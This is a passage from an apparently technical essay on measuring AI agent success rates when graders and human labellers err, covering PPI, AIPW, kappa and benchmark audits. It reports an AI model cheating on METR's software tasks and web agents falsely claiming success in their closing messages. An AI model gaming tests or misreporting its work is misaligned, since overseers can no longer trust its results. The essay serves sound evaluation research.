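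Suppose the agent from the running example makes 1,200 runs and people label a random 200 of them. On average, 180 of these are successes and 20 are failures. The grader passes 162 of the successes and 4 of the failures, or 166 in total. Its pass rate in the sample is therefore 83%, which is 7 points below the 90% success rate from the human labels. The grader also passes 83% of the other 1,000 runs, and adding the 7 points gives a corrected success rate of 90%. This calculation uses only the average difference between the grader's verdicts and the human labels, so a and b don't have to be estimated separately.

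Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same random labels. Here the interval is ± 5.1 points with PPI and ± 7.0 with Rogan–Gladen. But both are wider than the ± 4.2 points from using 200 human labels without a grader.

The trouble is that PPI counts every verdict at full weight, even when the grader is mediocre. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and lets the grader adjust them only as far as its verdicts are informative:

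θ = human success rate in the audit + λ × (grader's pass rate in the rest − grader's pass rate in the audit)

A random sample may happen to contain easier runs than the rest. If the grader passes 85% of the audited runs and 83% of the others, the audited runs were probably slightly easier, and the estimate should be lowered. The weight λ sets the size of this correction. At λ = 0 the grader has no influence, and at λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. The best value in the example is 0.37, which lowers the estimate here by about 0.7 percentage points.

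With that weight, the interval is ± 3.6 points, about what 270 human labels would give without a grader. Chen and colleagues show that for pass/fail verdicts no other method can do better in large samples without further assumptions. The benefit is still modest. With unlimited graded runs, the share of labels that the grader saves approaches

J²θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

which is 31% for the running example. A better grader would save more, and at J = 0 the saving is zero. Choi and colleagues point to research showing that with few labels the estimate of λ itself adds considerable uncertainty, so PPI++ can do worse than plain human labels in a small audit.

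### Auditing some runs more than others

So far every run has had the same chance of an audit. In the running example, 98% of the runs that the grader passed really were successes, while the runs it failed were close to an even split, so a label on a failed run is much more informative. Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) lets the developer audit such runs more often without biasing the result. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, apply it to agent runs:

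1. The grader marks every run.
2. The developer gives each run a known probability π of an audit. It can depend on the verdict and on features such as the run's length, but it can't be zero for any run.
3. A random draw with these probabilities selects the runs that people will label.
4. A statistical model predicts each run's chance of success, g, from its verdict and features. The model must not have trained on that run's own label.
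5. An unaudited run counts as g. An audited one counts as g + (y − g)/π, where y is 1 if the person found a success and 0 if not.
6. The average over all runs is the estimated success rate.

The fifth step removes the model's errors. Take a failed run for which the model predicts a 95% chance of success, with an audit probability of 20%. The run has an 80% chance of going unaudited and counting as 0.95, and a 20% chance of being audited and counting as 0.95 − 0.95/0.2 = −3.8. Its average value is therefore 0, which is correct for a failed run. The same calculation for a successful run gives 1. A bad model or grader makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

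In the running example, the best design audits about 39% of the mismatches and 12% of the passes. It uses 200 labels on average and narrows the interval to ± 3.1 points. For 1,200 runs and about 200 labels, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 83% ± 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a and b from the audit | 90% ± 7.0 |
| PPI | 90% ± 5.1 |
| Human labels only | 90% ± 4.2 |
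| PPI++ | 90% ± 3.6 |
| AIPW, more audits of mismatches | 90% ± 3.1 |

The best audit probabilities depend on how uncertain each kind of run is, which the developer has to learn from a first round of random audits. The gain over auditing all runs at the same rate can also be small. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, using the same rate gave a variance only 8% above that of the best possible design. On their semi-synthetic benchmark of four agents, AIPW's largest bias was below 0.3 points with either kind of audit, and its 95% intervals contained the true success rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

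Auditing only the mismatches would invalidate the method, because the passes would have no chance of being audited and nobody would find the failures among them. Stopping the audit as soon as the interval looks good enough also makes the interval unreliable. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every run, up to 3,000 runs, the intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 54% of their simulations. Their sequence of wider intervals, which stays valid however often someone checks it, did so in 99.5% of the simulations.

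An audit can be guided by a model's stated confidence instead of a grader's output. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's exam answers into groups by the model's stated confidence, drew random samples from each group, and weighted the groups by size. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.5 points, slightly less than the 2.8 expected from a simple random sample. Models are often overconfident, but that doesn't bias this estimate because their confidence is used only to group the answers. When each group got the same number of labels instead, the typical error rose to 4.6 points because the large groups got too few.

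### What each approach assumes

Rogan–Gladen assumes the grader's error rates are the same on the calibration runs and the test runs. The audit methods assume nothing about the grader's errors, but they require the labelled runs to be drawn at random, with known probabilities, from the runs under evaluation.

This difference explains Lee and colleagues' claim that their estimator stays unbiased when the calibration and test sets differ. Suppose a developer applies PPI to the earlier calibration set of 100 good runs and 100 bad ones. The grader passes 90 of the good runs and 20 of the bad ones, or 55% overall, while people pass 50%. PPI subtracts the 5-point difference from the measured 83%, giving 78%, when the correction should have raised it. Rogan–Gladen uses only the error rates within each class, so it returns 90% regardless of the proportion of good runs in the calibration set. Lee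 and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the test success rate was 50% and the calibration success rate varied from 25% to 75%.

Their claim therefore covers a change in the mix of good and bad runs, but it fails if the runs within each class become harder or easier to grade. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and name response length and style as possible causes. The assumption that grading difficulty stays the same within each class is most doubtful when the failed runs in the calibration set come from another source, such as someone injecting faults into good runs. If those faults are more obvious than the agent's own, the estimate of b will be too low.

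Grader error rates can differ greatly between short and long runs. In an analysis of Lù and colleagues' web-browsing runs, cited by Ameur and colleagues, three model-based graders passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% of the successful runs among the longest, which included runs cut off at the step limit. Length may not be the cause, since long runs probably also involve harder tasks. A calibration set of mostly short runs would still badly underestimate the false-fail rate on long ones. Reusing error rates measured on one agent for another carries the same risk.

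One remedy is to estimate a and b separately for each kind of run, correct each group, and average the results, but this needs many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and amount of tool use, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures per group. With 600 labels, the groups that met this minimum covered only 21% of the runs. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, and the group-by-group correction was still wrong by 7.7 points on average. An AIPW estimate based on a random audit of 12% of the runs was wrong by about 2 points.

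Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit as the default when people are available to label runs, because its validity depends on a random draw that the evaluator controls. I expect most developers to prefer it for that reason, and it also gives narrower intervals. Rogan–Gladen is still useful when runs keep arriving and nobody can label each new batch, as long as someone occasionally checks whether the old error rates still hold.

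### When only bounds are available

Sometimes a developer knows only roughly how often a grader errs. Suppose a is between 5% and 15% and b is between 10% and 30%. A pass rate of 83% then implies a true success rate between 82% and 97%, before allowing for sampling error. Grading more runs can't narrow that range.

Bounds can be more useful when combined with some labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds on maximum likelihood, which finds the values of θ, a and b that make the observed data most probable. The data are six counts: the four combinations of human label and grader verdict among the labelled runs, and the numbers of passes and mismatches among the unlabelled runs. Without constraints, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples, according to Chen and colleagues' formulas. But with few labels, the estimates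 of a and b can be implausible and distort the estimate of θ. Shen and colleagues prevent this by restricting each error rate to an interval.

The method can use bounds from any source, but Shen and colleagues calculate theirs from the labelled runs. Each interval contains the middle 75% of the values that are plausible given the labels, and it narrows as labels accumulate. If the grader fails 2 of 20 labelled successes, for example, the method constrains a to between about 6% and 22%. If it fails 20 of 200, the interval is about 8% to 13%.

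Bounds calculated this way use no information about the grader beyond the labels, and they are often wrong. Each interval misses the true rate about a quarter of the time, so both are right at once only a little more than half the time. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias in exchange for a less variable estimate. In their tests, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that groups runs by the grader's confidence and applies the method within each group had an error up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Reliable bounds from an outside source could help more, but a wrong bound would bias the estimate no matter how many runs the grader marked.

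Bounds are also appropriate when the calibration set contains no runs of some kind. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, one fifth of an agent's runs were of a kind that nobody had labelled. Those runs could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to all the runs gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the lower bound.

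## Why does agreement with human judgement limit certainty?

The corrections in the previous section assume that human labels are correct. A grader's measured false-fail rate is the share of human-passed runs that it fails. But people make mistakes, and two people who read the same run sometimes reach different verdicts, so some of the apparent grader error may be human error.

### Agreement and kappa

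Percent agreement is the share of runs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleading when nearly all runs pass. Suppose people pass 950 of 1,000 runs, and a grader passes all 1,000 without reading them. The grader agrees with the people 95% of the time, but it misses all 50 failures and its J is 0.

Cohen's kappa, which the KnownLieBench researchers used to admit their graders, corrects for chance agreement as follows:

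κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement. E is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same share of passes but assigned them at random. Here E is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, the same as A, so kappa is 0.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. In this benchmark, agents use tools to carry out requests that involve images. A language model plays the user, and a grader checks whether this simulated user behaved plausibly. On 100 runs, the grader agreed with a human annotator 77% of the time. The annotator had passed 90 of the runs, so a grader that passed every run would have agreed 90% of the time. The benchmark's grader caught 4 of the 10 runs the annotator had failed and wrongly failed 17 of the other 90, for a kappa of 0.14.

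Ma and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of bad users, but rarity explains little of it. Kappa equals J when good and bad runs are equally common, and their grader's J is only 0.21, so its kappa would be low even with an equal mix. Rarity can have a larger effect on other graders. When the grader from the running example (a = 10%, b = 20%) judges an agent that succeeds 98% of the time instead of 50%, its agreement with a perfect labeller rises from 85% to 90%, while its kappa drops from 0.70 to 0.21.

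Neither measure shows in which direction a grader errs. Ma and colleagues also compared graders of the agent itself with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 runs:

| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | a | b | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 27% | 4% | 34 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 7% | 18% | 51 |

The experts passed 44 runs. The two graders look the same on agreement and kappa, but one understates the success rate by 10 points and the other overstates it by 7.

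### How often people agree about agent runs

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones. Two to four students labelled each run independently, and they could see the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. On average, two students agreed on 88.4% of runs. About half of the runs succeeded, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77.

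Ma and colleagues' three experts did about equally well, with 89.3% pairwise agreement and a kappa of 0.78. The published figures imply that they were unanimous on 84 of the 100 runs and split on the other 16.

These numbers put a lower limit on human error. If a run has a right verdict, then when two people disagree about whether it passed, one of them is wrong. With disagreement on 11.6% of runs, the average student must be wrong on at least 5.8%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit, because two people who make the same mistake agree.

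Agreement tends to be lower when the question calls for more judgement. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares a grader with human labels on whether the agent achieved the outcome and whether it went about the task properly. Agreement (kappa) was lower on the second question in all three of the paper's settings. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had two research assistants rate chatbot replies for eight behaviours, such as flattery and the reinforcement of delusions, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.41.

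### A perfect grader with imperfect labels

Suppose a grader never makes a mistake, and a developer tests it against labels that are wrong 5% of the time, for good and bad runs alike. The agent's true success rate is 90%. For 1,000 runs, the results are:

| | Labeller passes | Labeller fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes (the run succeeded) | 855 | 45 |
| Grader fails (the run failed) | 5 | 95 |

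The labeller marked 140 runs as failures, and the grader passed 45 of them. The grader's false-pass rate appears to be 32%, but it is really zero. Its apparent false-fail rate is 5 out of 860, or 0.6%. The labeller is equally accurate on good and bad runs, but good runs are so common that a 5% error rate on them produces nearly a third of the labelled failures.

Putting these rates into the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

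(0.90 − 0.321) / (1 − 0.006 − 0.321) = 0.86

The raw pass rate of 90% was exactly right, and the correction made it less accurate. The corrected rate, 86%, is the share of runs that the labeller passes. PPI and the other audit methods would also give 86%, since they estimate the pass rate the labeller would give after reading every run. More labels would only narrow the interval around 86%.

The error can go the other way if the calibration set has a different mix of good and bad runs. If half the runs in the set are good, the same labeller makes both of the perfect grader's error rates appear to be 5%, which gives a corrected success rate of 94%. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore works across different mixes of runs only when the labels are right.

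Imperfect labels can also lead a developer to choose the wrong grader. The perfect grader agrees with the labeller on 95% of runs, but a grader that reproduced all of the labeller's mistakes would agree on 100%.

### Correcting for known human error

If someone knows how often the labellers err, the same algebra that corrects a grader can correct the labellers. Choi and colleagues derive the formula in an appendix. Let r be the share of runs that the labellers pass, and a_H and b_H their false-fail and false-pass rates. Then

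θ = (r − b_H) / (1 − a_H − b_H)

In the example this is (0.86 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.90, which is the true rate.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 200 perfect labels of random runs, the 95% interval was ± 4.2 points. With labels that are wrong 5% of the time, it is ± 5.3 points if the labellers' error rates are known exactly, and ± 6.9 if they are estimated from 100 good and 100 bad runs with trustworthy verdicts. A panel of experts could provide those verdicts, or the runs could be built so that their outcome is certain, like the support-desk runs with injected faults in the first section.

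Recovering the grader's own error rates takes a further assumption. Let G be the share of all runs that are good and pass the grader, and B the share that are bad and pass it. In the example, the grader and the labeller both pass 85.5% of runs, and the grader alone passes 4.5%. So

0.95G + 0.05B = 0.855
0.05G + 0.95B = 0.045

The solution is G = 0.90 and B = 0. The grader passes every good run and no bad ones, as it should.

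These equations assume that human and grader errors are independent given the truth. Among good runs, the grader must be equally likely to fail a run whether or not the labeller failed it, and the same must hold for wrong passes among bad runs. This is doubtful for agent runs, because some are hard to judge and because an agent's confident closing message can mislead both people and models.

Even moderate overlap between the grader's mistakes and the labellers' can make the grader look much more accurate than it is. Suppose the grader from the running example repeats 30% of the labellers' mistakes, when independence would imply 10% on good runs and 20% on bad ones. The equations then give a false-pass rate of 9% when the true rate is 20%, and nothing in the result looks suspicious. The corrected success rate is unaffected, since it depends only on the labellers' verdicts and their error rates.

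Usually nobody has measured how often the human labellers are wrong. Choi and colleagues point out that a single imperfect label per run then isn't enough to determine the success rate. A developer can still calculate a range by assuming that labellers wrongly pass at most 5% of failed runs and wrongly fail at most 5% of successful ones. If the labellers pass 86% of runs, the true success rate is then between 85% and 91%, before allowing for sampling error.

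### Slips and shared mistakes

The remedy depends on why people disagree. Some errors are slips, such as overlooking a screenshot or clicking the wrong button, and adding labellers reduces these quickly. If three people each err on 5% of runs, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong on 0.7% of runs. With five people, that falls to about 0.1%.

*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for graders of agents that operate computers, uses three independent annotators for every run, followed by a consensus and review stage. Reviewers discard runs that still have problems. This makes the labels more reliable, but a grader in everyday use also has to judge the kinds of run they discard, and its error rate on those may be higher.

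Adding labellers doesn't correct mistakes that they all make. Suppose everyone misjudges the same 3% of runs, and each person also independently misjudges 2% of the rest. Two people would then agree about 96% of the time, but a majority verdict would still be wrong on at least 3% of runs, however many people voted.

People who work from the same instructions and evidence are likely to share some mistakes. Ma and colleagues gave their experts the same instructions, completion criteria and database changes that the grader received. This makes the comparison fair, but an error in the completion criteria would mislead all three experts as well as the grader. Training can create shared mistakes too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that training a model with human feedback can make human evaluators accept more of its wrong outputs.

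Expert labels can contain more errors than agreement figures suggest. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* includes a recheck of the web-browsing labels from Lù and colleagues. An expert reviewed 30 randomly chosen runs that had finished within the step limit and been labelled successful, and judged 8 (27%) to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to open the item whose image is a desktop screenshot, but chose a spring mattress with a phone screenshot.

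The recheck is weak evidence because it covered only thirty runs and used one expert. The true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, and the recheck doesn't show whether a second annotator would have caught these errors. As the first section reported, the benchmarks' official rules rejected 44% of the runs labelled successful. If the 27% held for all the success labels, well over half of those rejections might have been correct.

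### Standards that leave the case open

Sometimes people disagree because the standard doesn't settle the case, and then no one has made a mistake.

Standards can also change while people apply them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool that suggests grading criteria, writes graders for them, and picks the graders that best match a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts. They watched nine industry practitioners use it. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to refine the criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They also found that some criteria depended on the outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

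Criteria drift can make a grader look less accurate than it is. If a labeller becomes stricter halfway through a calibration set and doesn't revise the early labels, a grader that applies the final standard perfectly will seem to fail good runs in the early part of the set. A developer can reduce this problem by having people label a trial batch, settling the rubric, and then relabelling from the start.

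A rubric can also list clear criteria without specifying how to weigh them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) opens with two answers to a question about getting to campus. One gives two travel options and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option and is shorter. Each meets two of the four criteria, so either can win by 0.70 to 0.30, depending on which criteria get more weight.

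Pan and colleagues gave six models, without reasoning enabled, the exact criterion scores for pairs like this and told them to name a winner only if one answer was better on some criterion and worse on none. The models handled all 2,855 clear cases correctly, but they also named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the rule required them to say the result was undetermined. Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 such judgements. But reasoning can't supply a weighting that the rubric leaves out. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts where GPT-6.1-sol read the full answers under a rubric with no stated weights, it chose a winner without declaring the assumption it needed.

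Specifying the weights wouldn't remove all the disagreement either. Pan and colleagues applied their rule to human ratings from an existing dataset. When the rule used a rater's own criterion scores, it contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When it used other raters' average scores, it contradicted the rater's preference in 28.8%. So these raters mostly differed in how they scored the individual criteria.

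That research concerns pairs of chatbot answers, but agent runs can involve the same kind of conflict. The airline agent in the first section followed the written policy but defeated its purpose. A rubric that mentions both the policy's wording and its purpose without ranking them doesn't determine a verdict. Ma and colleagues avoid one form of the problem by requiring a run to meet all five of their criteria, so a strength on one can't make up for a failure on another.

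The choice of standard can matter far more than labelling errors. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The result therefore depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and scored those runs.

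Research & Development World gives the three results:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the runs throws away data from some of the most informative tasks. Even if every reviewer agreed on which runs involved cheating, the highest estimate would still be about 24 times the lowest. The appropriate estimate depends on whether we want to know what the model can do within the rules or how often it can satisfy the tests by any means.

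### Is human agreement a floor under the error?

If experts agree on only 89% of runs, that roughly limits how certain we can be about a single verdict, though not necessarily how precisely we can know an agent's overall performance. When a grader and a labeller disagree about a run and the record offers no further evidence, we can conclude only that one of them is wrong.

A developer can, however, subtract known errors from an average. With 10,000 labels and a 5% error rate, the corrected success rate in the example has an interval of ± 0.8 points. The correction depends on knowing the human error rates well. If the developer believes that the labellers wrongly fail 3% of good runs when they really fail 5%, the estimate is 88% instead of 90%, and more labels won't fix the error.

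A grader can agree with the final labels more often than humans agree with each other. Wang and colleagues' best grader matched the final labels on 90.9% of runs, while two students agreed with each other on 88.4%. When two students disagreed, the final label matched one of them, so the average student matched the final labels about 94% of the time. That comparison somewhat favours the students, because their own verdicts helped determine the labels, but it gives no reason to think the grader was more accurate than a student.

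Ma and colleagues make a similar comparison when they describe Claude Sonnet 4.5's kappa of 0.71 as close to a human ceiling of 0.78. The 0.71 measures the grader's agreement with the experts' majority verdict, while the 0.78 measures individual experts' agreement with one another. An average expert's kappa against the majority would be about 0.89, so the gap between the grader and the experts is about 0.18 rather than 0.07.

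A grader can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's ratings correlated more strongly with each of two research assistants' ratings than the assistants' ratings did with each other (0.41). GPT-5 may have been less erratic than either assistant. If both assistants' ratings were the truth plus equal amounts of independent noise, a perfect grader would correlate with each of them at 0.64. But GPT-5 could also have shared some biases with both assistants, and the correlations alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

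Execution can replace human labels for some tasks. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* uses software tests, and for customer-service agents it checks the final database state. It treats both as reference standards, not ground truth, because tests can also be wrong or incomplete. Execution avoids human slips, but someone still has to choose what to check. In the paper's customer-service data, two agents scored nine points apart on the database check, and one grader reversed their order because it penalised a procedural habit that the check ignores. Whether the grader was wrong depends on whether that habit should count.

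Rechecking disagreements can show whether the person or the grader was more accurate. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had language models play simple games in which they chose one of two actions and sent the other player a message. A person and GPT-4o mini each recorded which action the message claimed, if any. They disagreed on 846 of 12,960 trials, and their kappa was 0.90. A second person labelled the disputed trials and agreed with the first person on 611, with the grader on 223, and with neither on 12.

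If the second person was always right, GPT-4o mini made about 2.7 times as many mistakes as the first person on the disputed trials. A newer grader might do better than GPT-4o mini, which is a small model from 2024. Still, the review found 223 labels where the grader was probably right and the first person wrong. A test that treated the first person's labels as the truth would have counted these as grader errors. Nobody rechecked the 12,114 trials on which the first person and the grader agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain in the data.

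## How often is the grader wrong when it fails an agent?

In studies that compare graders with human reviewers, the share of good runs that a grader fails (a) ranges from zero to more than 70%, and the share of failing verdicts that are wrong (w) ranges from zero to about 35%. Some of that spread comes from differences in grader quality, and the rest comes from how each study picked its runs, what evidence the grader received, and where the cutoff between pass and fail was.

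### Web-browsing runs graded in 2025

Lù and colleagues' web-browsing runs are a good starting point because nobody chose them based on how they were graded. Four agents attempted tasks from five benchmarks. Six researchers who study web agents labelled the runs, using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning. On one agent's runs on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, a second annotator agreed with the first 89.3% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded.

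The results for graders cover 1,106 of the runs. The published success rates imply that 295 of these succeeded and 811 failed, which is enough to convert each grader's precision and recall into error rates:

| Grader | a | b | Passes that were right | Mismatches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 44% | 4% | 83.8% | 14% (130 of 909) |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 13% | 69.8% | 7% (50 of 755) |
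| Qwen2.5-VL | 10% | 18% | 64.3% | 4% (30 of 694) |
| NNetNav | 18% | 27% | 52.5% | 8% (52 of 643) |

The three model-based graders in the table differ in their inputs as well as their models. NNetNav, an older design, reads another model's summaries of how each page changed. The other two read the agent's steps and a text outline of the final page.

Of the 12 model-based graders, GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, so at least 30% of the runs that each grader passed were actually failures. The graders often accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. In one run, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the grader passed the run.

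The rules' failing verdicts were much more reliable, partly because 73% of the runs really had failed. The rules rejected so many successful runs that the success rate came out at 18%, compared with 27% under the experts' judgments and 32% under the GPT-4o grader's. If the rules had the same error rates on an agent that succeeded on 80% of its runs, about 65% of their failing verdicts would be wrong.

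Averages like these hide large differences between tasks. The GPT-4o grader failed 5% of the good runs on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks in the business software ServiceNow. On WorkArena++, which has longer tasks in the same software, it failed 44% of the good runs.

The rules also underestimated some agents more than others. On WebArena, the experts put the GPT-4o agent's success rate at 42.3% and the Qwen agent's at 33.3%. The rules put them at 25.6% and 29.5%, which reverses their ranking.

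All of these figures depend on the expert labels. If many success labels are wrong, as the recheck in the previous section suggests, the rules' actual false-fail rate is lower than 44%, and the model-based graders' false-pass rates are higher than the table shows.

### Newer graders on the same collection

*To Jev or Not to Jev* tested newer models as graders on 292 runs from this collection, excluding those with labels marked "unsure". The published figures imply 92 successes and 200 failures. Four of the graders write out an answer: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. When these four passed a run, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, much better than in 2025, but they passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs.

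That puts their false-fail rates between 35% and 65%. From these ranges, their false-pass rates must lie between about 2% and 9%. Each grader therefore wrongly failed 32 to 60 runs and wrongly passed between 4 and 18. In the 2025 results, the GPT-4o grader wrongly failed 50 runs and wrongly passed 106, so the more common error has changed from false passes to false failures. Between 14% and 24% of the newer graders' failing verdicts were wrong.

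Each grader gives a probability that a run succeeded, and the study counted anything below 50% as a failure. AUROC measures how well a grader ranks runs regardless of that cutoff. It is the chance that a random successful run gets a higher probability than a random failed one. The four graders scored between 0.874 and 0.933, with Opus 5.5 the highest. They usually ranked successful runs above failed ones but gave many successful runs a probability below 50%, so these errors don't show that the newer models are worse judges of agents.

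Two smaller models in the same study show how much the cutoff affects error rates. Kev-4B and Jev 1.14 are "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text. They rank runs about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.887 and 0.895. At the 50% cutoff, Kev-4B fails 12% of good runs and passes 22% of bad ones, while Jev fails 47% of good runs and passes 3.5% of bad ones. Raising Kev-4B's cutoff until about 82% of its passes were right increased its false-fail rate from 12% to 71%. A developer who uses a model with a different cutoff therefore can't rely on its published false-fail rate.

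The newer graders also had less evidence than the experts. They received no screenshots, and the study cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters per step and the outline of the final page to 12,000 characters. A cautious grader that sees no proof of success will tend to fail the run, so some false failures may come from the missing evidence. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the sample and the prompts changed along with the models.

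### Rereading 150 recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for false failures by re-examining 150 runs that five benchmarks' rule-based checks had scored as failures. They drew 93 runs from Lù and colleagues' collection and 57 from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks on a virtual machine. They sampled at random, spreading the runs across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications.

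Each run received one of four labels:

- *Genuine failure*: the run doesn't satisfy the task, and a human grader would reject it too.
- *Evaluator false negative*: the outcome satisfies the task, but the checker rejects it.
- *Broken task*: the task is impossible, its reference answer is out of date, or the environment prevents the agent from finishing.
- *Unclear*: the record doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.

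| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failure | Evaluator false negative | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The agent had really failed in 122 runs (81%). Many of these failures are easy to confirm from the record. In 36 of them, the agent's main fault was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

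Dong and colleagues count both false negatives and broken tasks as wrong verdicts, which gives 23 of 150, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The two faults need different repairs. On WebArena, the checks rejected acceptable answers, such as a correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHA pages. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

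Every run in the audit's sample was a recorded failure, so the audit can estimate w, the share of failing verdicts that are wrong, but not how often the checks pass bad runs. It also can't estimate a, the chance that a good run fails, which can be very different from w. Lù and colleagues' expert labels imply that 24% of the checks' failing verdicts on WebArena were wrong, close to the 22% that Dong and colleagues found with different reviewers. On VisualWebArena the figures are 15% and 13%. But the same expert labels imply that the WebArena checks rejected 46% of the good runs, about twice the estimate a reader would get by using 22% as the chance that a good run fails.

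The two sets of labels differ more on AssistantBench. An expert who can only mark a run as successful or unsuccessful has to count a run blocked by a CAPTCHA as unsuccessful. Five of the 23 AssistantBench runs in the audit involved broken tasks, and with only two labels they would have counted as the agent's failures.

The 15.3% depends on the reviewers as well as the sample. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs separately. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the label or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they had agreed. On this set, Claude judged 7.7% of the benchmark verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 13.5%, and the two human groups 13.5% and 20.2%. Dong and colleagues chose most of the 104 runs because the models disagreed, so none of these four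 percentages is a general error rate. But they show that changing the reviewer can move the result about as much as sampling error does.

The human groups agreed on the label for 85.6% of the 104 runs (kappa 0.59). For the other 46 runs, the final label is the one the two models agreed on, so a mistake they shared would have gone unnoticed.

Dong and colleagues also had the two models repeat their reviews without the screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 reported 8 evaluator false negatives instead of 14, and Claude reported 6 instead of 10. A text-only audit would therefore have found only about 60% as many wrongly failed runs and made the benchmarks' checks look more accurate than they were.

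### Four evaluators on customer-service runs

On customer-service tasks, the common model-based grader has the opposite fault and passes nearly everything. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on airline and retail tasks from τ2-bench for a total of 2,160 runs. Four evaluators graded every run:

- *Native scoring* is the benchmark's own rule, which compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key.
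- The *model-based grader* is GPT-4.1 mini, which reads the transcript without the answer key or the airline's or shop's policy.
- The *grader with policy* is the same model with the policy document added to its prompt.
- The *boundary check* is a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one occurred.

Im and a product manager at the same organisation labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the answer key. They answered three questions about each run: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether its decision to change the database was right. They agreed on the first question 84.2% of the time, and they settled their disagreements in a meeting.

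Im had deliberately included runs on which the evaluators disagreed, so raw counts from the 120 would exaggerate the error rates. The study corrects for this by weighting each run according to how many of the 2,160 it represents. The weighted results for the first question give these error rates:

| Evaluator | a | b | J | Mismatches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 20% | 16% | 0.64 | 24% |
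| Boundary check | 3% | 50% | 0.47 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3% | 92% | 0.04 | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0% | 88% | 0.13 | 0% |
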